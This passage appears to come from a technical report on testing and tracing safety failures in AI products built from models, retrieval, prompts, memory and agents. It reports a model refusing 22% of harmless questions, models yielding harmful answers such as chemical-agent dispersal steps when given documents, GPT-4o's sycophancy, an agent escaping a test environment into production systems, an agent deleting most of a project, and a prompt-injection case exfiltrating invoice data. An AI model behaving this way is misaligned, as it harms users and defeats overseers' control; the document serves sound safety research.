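Zephyr had no safety training left to lose. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was bad at using any documents. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions answerable from Wikipedia, while most of the other models refused less than 2%. A deployer that counted only unsafe answers would have mistaken this weakness for caution.

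An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a text about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction and added harmful details from its own knowledge, which it would have withheld if asked directly. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training makes models less likely to answer dangerous questions but doesn't prepare them for requests to summarise sources.

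Adding retrieval changed the instructions as well as the documents, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which ran six models directly and through three kinds of harness, acknowledges a similar limit because each harness came with its own prompts, so any effect belongs to the whole package. A deployer deciding whether to release a product needs to know the effect of the whole package, but to repair the product, the deployer has to know which part to change. In the retrieval experiment, allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference to the results.

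Results from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, also did not hold once retrieval was added. An and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that broke a model's safeguards without retrieval failed when the model also received retrieved documents. Rewriting the prompts to suit the documents made them more effective, but a rewritten prompt can make the search return different documents. A team that reused its old attacks on the new product could therefore conclude that safety had improved while the model was answering ordinary harmful questions more often.

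The search program worked as specified in all these cases. Whether the model did too depends on what its developer had promised, as with the crisis service. Either way, retrieval circumvented a goal that the developer had expressed through safety training.

### Changing one retrieval condition at a time

A "safe" document in the 2025 study was one that two automatic judges had not both called harmful. Such a document could still contain facts that help to answer a harmful question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, therefore controlled the documents directly. They used 346 harmful questions and gave each model four versions of each:

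1. The question alone.
2. The question with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer.
3. The question with articles on the same topic that do not contain the answer.
4. The question with articles on unrelated harmless topics, such as climate change and birds.

Another model checked that the articles in the third version did not answer the question. The five models tested had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it.

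Every model gave the most unsafe answers when it had the article with the answer. This confirms the earlier study's main practical claim, that passing a safety test without retrieval doesn't show that a model is safe with it. Ordinary encyclopedia articles were enough to produce these answers, so an attacker doesn't have to plant anything in the document store.

The claim about safe documents was less well supported. With articles that were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their original rate of unsafe answers or fell below it. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became much less safe. It refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given the on-topic articles, it wrote that they lacked the information and still listed steps.

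A second measure makes even Qwen's result look milder. It records how often an answer conveyed the specific harmful content that the question asked for:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
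| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

On-topic articles raised Qwen's figure by only 1.4 percentage points, so most of its additional unsafe answers apparently did not contain the expected content. They may still have contained other harmful advice.

The earlier study also found that models became less safe as the number of documents grew. Length alone does not explain this, because all five models were safest with the unrelated articles, even though these usually came in threes and the article with the answer came alone. The earlier study concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. This held for Phi, which ranked first both times, but Qwen fell from third without retrieval to last when given the article with the answer or on-topic articles.

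Many of the refusals in the fourth version were statements that the documents lacked the information, and were unrelated to safety. A product that refuses for this reason may start answering once someone adds a document that contains the information, so testers should record the reason for each refusal.

The choice of judge also affects the results. On questions about fraud and scams, one judge flagged 0.2% of the answers while the other two flagged 15% and 16%. The general pattern was similar under all three judges, but a deployer worried mainly about fraud could have chosen the first judge and found almost no problem.

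Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each question only once, in English, on fairly small open models. They left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. They also tested models without the filters and safety instructions that a finished product would probably have. A deployer can run the same four versions on its own product, with its own documents and all its safeguards on.

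### Prompts and memories about the user

A deployer may describe the audience in the system prompt so that the model can tailor its answers. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of putting the same fact about a user in the system prompt and in the user's own message. They were concerned that several organisations can layer system prompts, usually without seeing each other's.

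They used six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian". Each model wrote 200 words about every group for every kind of user, and a program scored how negative the text was. For each described group *j*, the bias was the gap between the most and the least negative score *s* across the users *i*:

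*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

A model that described centrists the same way to everybody would score zero for that group. The next table gives the average bias when the user's identity is in the system prompt, minus the average when it is in the user's message.

| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

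Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help to preserve economic inequality when the system prompt described the user as a socialist, and that centrists lack courage when it described the user as a nationalist. When users stated the same identities themselves, the model gave a fairly neutral description. Under those system prompts, a user who wanted to learn what centrists believe would have got criticism of them instead, without knowing that a hidden prompt was responsible.

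In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. In one scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four cases form six pairs, and only B and C changed places here, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For five of the six models, rankings differed more from those given without any identity when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. When the prompt only hinted at the identity, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hint was in the user's message.

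The cause of the difference is uncertain because the wording changed along with the placement. The system prompt told the model who it was talking to and also asked for answers that stay "true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. The extra instruction could account for some or all of the difference, since a model that wrote as a socialist might have been following it. A cleaner test would use the same words in both places. The experiment also didn't combine prompts from several organisations, so it shows that a system prompt can have unexpected effects but not how two such prompts interact.

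A deployer can test layers by running the same requests without its own prompt, with it, and with any customer's prompt added to it. If another company's layer is hidden, the deployer can at least test the product as users receive it.

Memory automatically brings in facts similar to the current conversation, sometimes months after the user mentioned them. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models to see whether memories from one area of life affect answers about another, and whether stored beliefs make the model agree too readily. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories can also weaken refusals, because they affect how the model interprets the user's intentions. For instance, a stored note that someone teaches chemistry might make a question about a toxic gas look like preparation for a lesson. The experiment used partly synthetic histories and agents without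 practical tools such as search, so it doesn't show what such a misreading would lead to in a product that can act. A deployer could find out by running its refusal tests on accounts with realistic memories as well as on empty ones.

### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

A product can also contain several agents that each hold part of the company's data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a case with three agents. One matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and the third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart. John wanted to keep his health private, but testing each agent separately would not have exposed the privacy problem because no single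 agent revealed this information.

They built 119 scenarios of this kind, with both sensitive and harmless facts to piece together. An attacking model, Qwen3-32B, asked the agents questions one after another. The experimenters gave it a correct plan of what to ask, so the results show how much leaks to an attacker that already has such a plan. They then tried several defences. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive attempts that failed, and the second is the share of harmless attempts that succeeded.

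| What each agent could use | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data and step-by-step reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| The above, a list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| The above, and an estimate of what the questioner already knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| A shared history of questions, with a vote in which any agent can block the answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

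In the first row, the sensitive attempts succeeded as often as the harmless ones, at 69% for Qwen and 66% for Gemini, so those agents apparently did not distinguish between the two. The sensitive attempts that failed may not have been refused, because the measure counts an attempt as blocked whenever the attacker ends up with the wrong answer, including through its own mistakes.

Asking each agent to estimate what the questioner knew stopped most leaks but also blocked more legitimate work. The defence that used a shared history and vote blocked less legitimate work. Patil and colleagues conclude that this collaborative defence gives the best balance, but for GPT-5 the simpler defence in the second row scored slightly higher on their combined measure (78.0% compared with 77.2%). The last three defences also depend on somebody listing the sensitive combinations in advance, so John would be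 unprotected if the deployer hadn't thought to list purchases combined with insurance claims.

The pairing of sensitive and harmless attempts is the part of the design most useful for testing. A tester can question several agents, pool their answers, and try to infer both something private and something the user is entitled to know. If the test included only sensitive attempts, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

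### Updates that pass separately

Some recent agents change their own harness as they work by saving memories, rewriting prompts, writing reusable procedures called skills, and creating tools. A team might test each update as it arrives and keep those that pass. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* examined what happens when two such updates are combined.

The experimenters generated updates with existing methods for improving agents and didn't design any of them to do harm. They chose a request and two updates to different components, then ran the agent with neither update, with each one separately, and with both. They kept a case only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. Any unsafe action in the run with both updates therefore had to come from the combination. To confirm this, they inspected the agent's behaviour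 and tool calls as well as the safety label.

Their illustration has the same form as Spera's example of two safe agents that are unsafe together. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another stores a bank account that the group may use. Together, the updates give Bob access to the account, which defeats the account owner's goal of controlling who can use it.

| Benchmark | Cases that passed separately | Unsafe together | Unsafe with the monitor running |
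|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |

In all, 43 of 1,411 combinations were unsafe (3%). The experiment was not meant to estimate how often such failures occur in real products. The AgentDojo cases were all variants of one request to calculate a refund, combined with a small pool of updates, so the 22 failures among them may reflect only a few distinct problems. Agent-SafetyBench contributed just 11 cases. For Agent Security Bench, the experimenters chose new tools that could take consequential actions the tasks had not authorised, such as shutting down a system. The experiment used one model, Qwen3-32B.

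The last column of the table comes from a monitor that checks combinations while the agent runs:

1. When a component changes, the monitor looks at which earlier components have interacted with related ones, and proposes combinations that include the new version.
2. A smaller language model discards the implausible combinations.
3. During a task, the monitor tracks which components are active. Once every member of a listed combination is active, it checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

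The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures. Checking every action stopped 42 but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task, while the monitor added 20 to 33. Two existing methods, which test the harness after each update but don't watch it run, left 12 and 14 failures. A test at update time can only reveal interactions that happen during the test, and a stored memory may have no effect until a particular request retrieves it.

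The monitor judged actions by the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to define failures. A deployer would lack this advantage and would have to decide what counts as harm. The monitor can also check only the combinations on its list. With it running, the agents completed their task, safely or unsafely, in between 55% and 63% of cases. There is no figure for the combined updates without the monitor, so its effect on task completion is unclear.

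### Choosing which combinations to test

As components are added, a product soon has too many configurations to test them all before release. Ten components with three settings each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, configurations. *Pairwise testing* uses a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings from two different components appears at least once. In this example there are 405 such pairs, because there are 45 ways to choose two components and nine combinations of settings for each choice.

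The set can be small because each configuration tests many pairs at once. With ten components, a single configuration contains 45 pairs, so at least nine are necessary. In practice it takes a few more, and programs that generate such sets need fewer than twenty. A smaller product with four components shows how this works. It has 81 configurations and 54 pairs, and nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Model | System prompt | Retrieved documents | Memory |
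|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Short | None | Empty |
| 2 | A | Long | On-topic | Unrelated |
| 3 | A | Tailored | With the answer | Related |
| 4 | B | Short | On-topic | Related |
| 5 | B | Long | With the answer | Empty |
| 6 | B | Tailored | None | Unrelated |
| 7 | C | Short | With the answer | Unrelated |
| 8 | C | Long | None | Related |
| 9 | C | Tailored | On-topic | Empty |

Each combination of settings in any two columns appears in exactly one row. Each row represents a series of requests, both harmful and harmless, because an LLM may fail only occasionally. As in the tests for lost instructions, 20 runs without a failure would not rule out a fairly common one.

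Each row contains six pairs, so when a row fails, the tester still has to find the cause. The tester can use the four configurations from the harness experiment, running the product with neither of the two suspected components, with each one alone, and with both.

Pairwise testing can miss harms that need three particular settings. Suppose the product is unsafe only when model B has the tailored prompt and a document with the answer. Tests 3, 5 and 6 each include two of these settings, but no test includes all three. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* found 18 cases in which three updates were unsafe together although every single update and every pair was safe. These made up 10.9% of the eligible cases on AgentDojo and 0.5% on Agent Security Bench. The product with ten components has 3,240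 combinations of three settings, and covering them all would take at least 27 configurations. A team that can't test that many could add to its pairwise tests the few combinations it identified as most dangerous in its hazard analysis, such as private data, text from outsiders and a tool that sends messages.

A row can also include a pair of settings without testing how they work together. If model C refuses every request under the long prompt, test 8 can't show how related memories behave without documents. In the AgentDojo experiment, 443 of the 600 cases were unusable because the agent had already failed the safety or task checks before the updates were combined. The method also depends on the list of settings. "On-topic documents" is one setting in the table but stands for thousands of different texts, any of which might cause a failure.

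How much a team needs to retest after an update depends on what changed. If the team with ten components adds a fourth option to one of them, such as a new prompt, it creates 27 new pairs. Three configurations cover them all, with the new prompt running alongside every other component on its first setting, then its second, then its third. Replacing the model can invalidate more of the earlier results, because the team tested every other pair with some model in place. A result for a prompt and a memory applies to that prompt and memory with the old model, and it may not hold for the new one. On-topic documents, for example, made Qwen much less safe but Llama no less safe. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. If a test record names all three, the team can see which results an update has made obsolete.

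Agents that update themselves add combinations much faster. If an agent has *n* versions each of its memories, prompts and tools, adding one version of any of them creates (1 + *n*)² − 1 new combinations with one or both of the others. With ten versions of each, saving one memory creates 120 new combinations. The agent may save it in the middle of a task, when nobody is there to run the tests again.

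## Tracing a harm back through the product

Any set of tests will miss some interaction harms, particularly in products that change between tests. Someone then has to trace the harm back to its cause. For example, the employee whose remark about feeling overwhelmed became a formal crisis report might complain to her employer. The employer runs the chatbot, but another company runs the service that flagged her message.

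### Five steps from a complaint to a cause

1. **Preserve the records.** Copy the logs before routine deletion removes them, and write down which model, prompts and settings the product was using that day. Keep a working copy of that version, since a rerun on an updated product would test something else.

2. **Reconstruct what each component received and passed on.** Put the steps in order, with the exact text that crossed each boundary. In this case, the reconstruction would show that the outside service had judged her remark together with weeks of messages about deadlines and late nights.

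3. **Check each component against its earlier specification.** Use the specification in force on the day, and record "met", "not met" or "no specification" for each component.

4. **Find the step where the goal was lost.** After each step, ask whether the product could still have met the employee's goal of getting some support without a formal record. It could after the database returned her messages. It still could after the service flagged them, because the server might have asked her whether she was in crisis. Once the server had opened a case, it couldn't. Repeat this for the other stakeholders' goals, which may have been lost at other steps.

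5. **Rerun with one component replaced or removed.** The first four steps produce a suspicion about the cause, and the rerun tests it. Run the session many times as it originally happened, then many times with the suspected component changed, and compare how often the harm occurs.

An investigator usually learns more by replacing a component than by removing it. Removing the outside service stops the server from opening a case, but so does removing the database connection the service depends on, or the server itself. Removal shows only that a component was necessary, which is true of every component in the chain. Replacing the service with its previous version, or with one that needs stronger evidence before it flags a message, shows whether this version made the difference. The experiment that paired each summariser with each agent worked the same way.

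When rerunning the product with one component changed, the investigator can replay the recorded outputs of the components before it but has to run the later ones again, because their input may now be different. The rerun also needs fake accounts so that it doesn't file more reports about real people.

Not every part can be swapped this easily. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison in which a cook can pick one ingredient out of a salad but not out of a blended soup. An investigator can switch off a filter in a minute, but undoing one change to a model's training may require training the model again.

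*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) offers a rule for the fourth step that works well for faults. Under this rule, an error began at a given step if that step received valid input and still produced the wrong output. If something earlier explains the error, the step inherited it. For an interaction harm, the rule may not identify a starting point, because every output was correct by its component's own specification.

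### Which records to keep, and who has them

In accountability research, *decision provenance* is a record of how data led to a decision. *Decision Provenance* (2018) includes in this record the data flows before the decision, their later effects, and the people and organisations involved. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds context, such as how the system was configured and what stage a workflow had reached. It also calls for *reviewability*, meaning that a product's records let other people examine how it was built and what it did.

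For the crisis report, these are the main records:

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The messages the database returned | Employer | Whether they were hers, recent and relevant |
| The exact text the outside service received, and its answer | Employer and service provider | Whether the service judged one remark or a longer history |
| The service's version and threshold on that day | Service provider | Whether its answer met its specification |
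| The full prompt, the model's version and its settings | Employer, or whoever hosts the model | What information the model had when it wrote its reply |
| The rule for opening a case, with the date of each change | Employer's product team | Why a flag became a case |
| What staff saw, and what they did | Human resources | Whether anyone checked the case |
| The specifications and contracts in force | Each party | Whether any component was at fault |

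Many products log only each component's output, which makes failures harder to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 220 failed runs of three agent systems. In 30% of runs, an LLM given the full record found the step that human experts blamed. Without the components' inputs and the description of the system, it did so in 17%. The paper also examined Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failed runs that contains only outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

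Recording the inputs need not be difficult. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the models that copied every request, response and tool call without changing the agents. A deployer can do the same at its own boundary. This won't capture the threshold used inside an external service, so the deployer needs a contract that requires the provider to record the threshold and hand over that record.

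Keeping full records also creates a privacy risk, because a log of everything employees told a mental health chatbot is at least as sensitive as the crisis report. The employer can limit who may open the log and delete entries after a fixed period, but it has to keep them long enough for people to notice a harm and complain.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that logging preserves evidence without establishing why a run failed, so a precise record can still be given the wrong explanation. For instance, a complete log can show that retrieval came before the flag, but only a rerun can show whether the flag depended on it.

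### A worked example with two changes

Suppose the employer had made two changes to the chatbot shortly before the complaint. All the figures in this example are invented.

- **Change A** attached the employee's earlier messages to the text that the outside service analysed, to give it more context.
- **Change B** removed a question that had asked flagged employees whether they wanted help, so that people in crisis would get it sooner.

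The investigator gives four versions of the product the same ordinary complaints from imaginary employees who are not in crisis and counts how often each version files a report.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0% | 3% |
| With A | 2% | 40% |

An employer willing to accept false reports in up to 5% of such conversations would have approved either change separately. With the earlier messages attached, the service could flag 40% of ordinary complaints, but if the question caught 95% of these mistakes, only 2% of ordinary complaints would lead to false reports. Without the earlier messages, the service could flag only 3%, so the rate would be at most 3% even with the question removed. With both changes, it would be 40%.

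The *interaction* is the part of the harm that the separate effects don't account for. If *h* is the rate of harm, it equals

*h*(A and B) − *h*(A) − *h*(B) + *h*(neither) = 40 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 35 percentage points

So 35 of the 40 points occur only when the changes are together.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole 40 points between the changes. It takes the increase that each change causes when it comes first and when it comes second, and averages the two:

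- A adds 2 points to the original product and 37 to the product that already has B. Its share is (2 + 37) / 2 = 19.5 points.
- B adds 3 points to the original product and 38 to the product that already has A. Its share is (3 + 38) / 2 = 20.5 points.

The shares add up to 40. Each consists of what the change does by itself plus half of the interaction.

Undoing A would reduce the harm by 37 points, almost twice its share, and undoing B would reduce it by 38, so the employer should not use these shares to choose a repair. Either repair alone would be nearly enough, so the employer can choose the one that costs less or does more for people in crisis.

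The one-point difference between the shares is probably meaningless too. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 11 points either way. The runs clearly show an interaction, but not which change had the larger share.

The shares also divide causal contribution rather than blame. The calculation ignores what each party knew, what it promised and whether it could have foreseen the result. The shares depend on how the investigator counts the changes. If removing the question had required two edits by different companies, neither effective without the other, the same method would divide the 40 points among three changes. A's share would drop from 19.5 to about 13.7, although A and its effects were the same. A company could therefore reduce its apparent share of the harm by persuading the investigator to count someone else's change as several.

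### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI investigated why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, but got no further than a plausible suspicion about the cause. It first gave a single cause, too much focus on short-term feedback, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces part of that explanation. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes.

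The suggested mechanism involves reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. OpenAI combines several kinds of score, and the model's behaviour depends on their relative weights. Adding the score based on users' ratings could therefore weaken the main score's influence, even if nobody changed the main score itself.

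OpenAI tested the combination before launch, following its usual process of testing adjustments independently, combining them into one model and evaluating that model. Most of the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. In the procedure above, the test suite's entry for sycophancy is therefore "no specification".

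The same gap limits what OpenAI can infer about the cause. If the separate tests of each change didn't measure sycophancy either, a change could have looked beneficial while making the model somewhat more sycophantic. Three such changes could add up to a serious problem without interacting. The ratings alone could also have caused most of the increase in sycophancy, which would fit the first explanation better. OpenAI also says that users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

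OpenAI reversed every change at once when it withdrew the update, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether the sycophancy came from one change or from several interacting. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and score each version for sycophancy. Testing every combination of the three changes it names would take eight versions, and the update included other changes too. OpenAI's account reports no such comparison, so the interaction remains a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has publicly tested.

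The quickest remedy was to edit the system prompt, which involved no training. OpenAI did this late on the Sunday after the launch to reduce much of the harm, and began the full withdrawal the next day. Changing a component that did not cause a harm may be the best way to limit it quickly.

In a 2026 incident with a clearer fault, an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee et al., 2026) reports that the agent first exploited vulnerabilities in OpenAI's test environment. If the environment was specified to contain the agent, a component failed, and the incident was not purely an interaction harm. To reconstruct the events, investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to go through them repeatedly, and each pass turned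 up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

### Asking a model to find the step

Few deployers have time to read so much, and even short logs are slow to label. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, a collection from multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles pass work to one another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the collection, tests whether an LLM could do the labelling. Given the log of a failed run, the LLM has to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

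The best method for naming agents was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming steps was right 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have scored about 21% and 12%. Results have since improved considerably:

| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
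| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model for each column | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The second and third rows describe tests in which the LLM was not given the correct answer to the original task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the whole collection. Its method maps which steps used information from which other steps, marks where errors entered and spread, and prompts GPT-4o to identify which correction would have made the run succeed.

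The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on the logs without such help. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent responsible for a failure, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best at finding the responsible step in long logs. The percentages are consistent with a test on about 63 short and 28 long logs, in which case a single long log changes the result by 3.6 points. The top figures are therefore less certain than those of Liao and colleagues.

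Even the best of these models picks the wrong step in about six in ten long logs. Naming the right agent is much easier, partly because there are only a few to choose from. But knowing the agent may not help with a repair. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of long logs but the right step in only 7%, often blaming "the right agent for the wrong reason".

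The position of the labelled step can also inflate scores. If decisive errors tend to occur early, a method that favours early steps will score well without analysing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much better a method does than a guess based on position alone.

Logs from real products may be far longer than these. The median short log in Who&When has about 2,400 tokens, while Raj and colleagues collected 50 failures whose logs have a median of 286,000. They found that an LLM tends to settle on a plausible cause before it has read all the relevant evidence. When they repeatedly told Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it hadn't examined, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Just asking it to reconsider had almost no effect. On short logs, where it had already read most of the evidence,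 the further prompting often made it abandon a correct answer.

### Whether there is one decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. If a run contains several, they choose the earliest. This makes scoring easy because every run has one right answer, but the definition works poorly for interaction harms.

In the invented example, the false reports almost disappear if the employer undoes either A or B, so both would count as decisive in most of the affected runs. The rule then selects A, because the product attaches the earlier messages before it decides whether to open a case. *DCFA* (2026) has a different rule for errors that jointly cause a failure when no single correction fully repairs it. That rule selects the error whose correction helps most, which would be B, because correcting it helps by 38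 points and correcting A helps by 37. The most useful fact about the case is missing from both answers: 35 of the 40 points depend on the combination of A and B.

The definition has the opposite problem when two components could each cause the harm alone. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's formatting step cuts off the warning about alcohol, and a later step that prepares text messages would also cut it off. Liao and colleagues and *ReCast* (2026) define the test as correcting one step and letting the rest of the run unfold. If a tester corrects only the formatting step, the customer still gets no warning. Correcting only the later step doesn't help either, so neither error is decisive. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions. Under their version, the formatting step is decisive, but a team that repaired only that step would still send customers messages without the warning.

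Researchers also disagree about which step to blame when a later component should have caught a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the first agent is to blame under Zhang and colleagues' rule, while Chen and colleagues blame the second because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. An LLM that gives the same answer about the same log could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

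Experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure when they aren't asked to choose just one. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. Some disagreed because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with a program. Because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, they may have agreed more often about the worst one.

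In and colleagues argue that LLMs look poor at this task mainly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. When they compared the models' ranked lists of steps with the experts' combined rankings, all the models did much better than chance. But matching a ranking is a more lenient test than finding one exact step, so this result doesn't show that the low step accuracies were a mistake. Combining models from different developers gave better rankings than asking one model several times.

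Larger benchmarks may not help much with interaction harms. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains, Who&When Pro puts an error into one step of a run and asks the LLM to find it. Each run therefore has only one cause by design. The audit also found cues in Who&When Pro that can give away the answer. The failures in the original Who&When are wrong answers to research questions, so it would not include a product that answered correctly while filing a false report about the user.

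*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores every action in a run by its importance instead of attributing the result to a single step. Separate scores still don't show which actions mattered only in combination.

For now, an LLM is more useful for suggesting where to look than for determining the cause. An investigator can ask several models for candidate steps, keep the four most plausible, and run eleven versions of the product: one with no steps changed, four with one step changed, and six with two changed. Changing two steps at once would expose the pharmacy's problem, since the warning reaches the customer only when both steps keep it.

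## Changing the design so that goals are still met

After an investigation finds where a goal failed, the product team can usually choose among several repairs. Hong and colleagues distinguish measures that prevent a hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the severity of the loss. The table lists six measures in roughly that order, using the workplace chatbot that files crisis reports as an example.

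| Measure | Goal loss it suits | In the crisis chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a link or a capability | Unmet or circumvented goals, if the product can do without the step | The server can no longer file formal reports |
| Enforce a rule in software outside the model | Circumvented goals | The server refuses to send an employee's messages to anyone except a counsellor |
| Check the outcome against the original goal | Both, especially when several correct steps lead to a wrong result | A second check runs before the server files a report |
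| Ask for confirmation before an irreversible act | Both, if a person knows something the product doesn't | The employee or a counsellor has to agree to the report |
| Pass goals and uncertainty along with the data | Unmet goals, if a later step lacks information | The crisis service sends "possible crisis" and how often such flags are wrong |
| Monitor and allow reversal | Any loss the other measures miss | The employee can object to a report before anyone reads it |

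The strongest measure is not always the best, because the measures at the top of the table tend to remove the most benefits. Neumann and Singh point out that a repair may have to balance a component's benefits against its risks.

### Removing a capability or enforcing a rule

Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An agent without write access can't damage the database, even if its model behaves badly and nobody notices. That makes this a strong argument for limiting access, though it is an engineering argument and not a measured result.

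Restricting what a product can do makes it less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that an ill-fitting sandbox contributed to 41 of them. These sandboxes blocked ordinary work, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside them pushed users to switch them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Removing formal reports from the crisis chatbot would prevent every false report, but it would also end any help that reports bring to people in crisis.

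Enforcing a rule in software limits how a capability is used without removing it, so it suits circumvented goals. Unlike pinning, enforcement works even if the model doesn't follow the rule.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested such software in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and try to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed both the email tool and the recipient, so a check of this last step alone finds nothing wrong. Their gate records which data went into each file and, before the agent acts, compares this record with the user's restriction.

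With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, the gate reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104, and results with a second small model were similar. But the gate needs good records. When some were missing, blocking every action it couldn't assess reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

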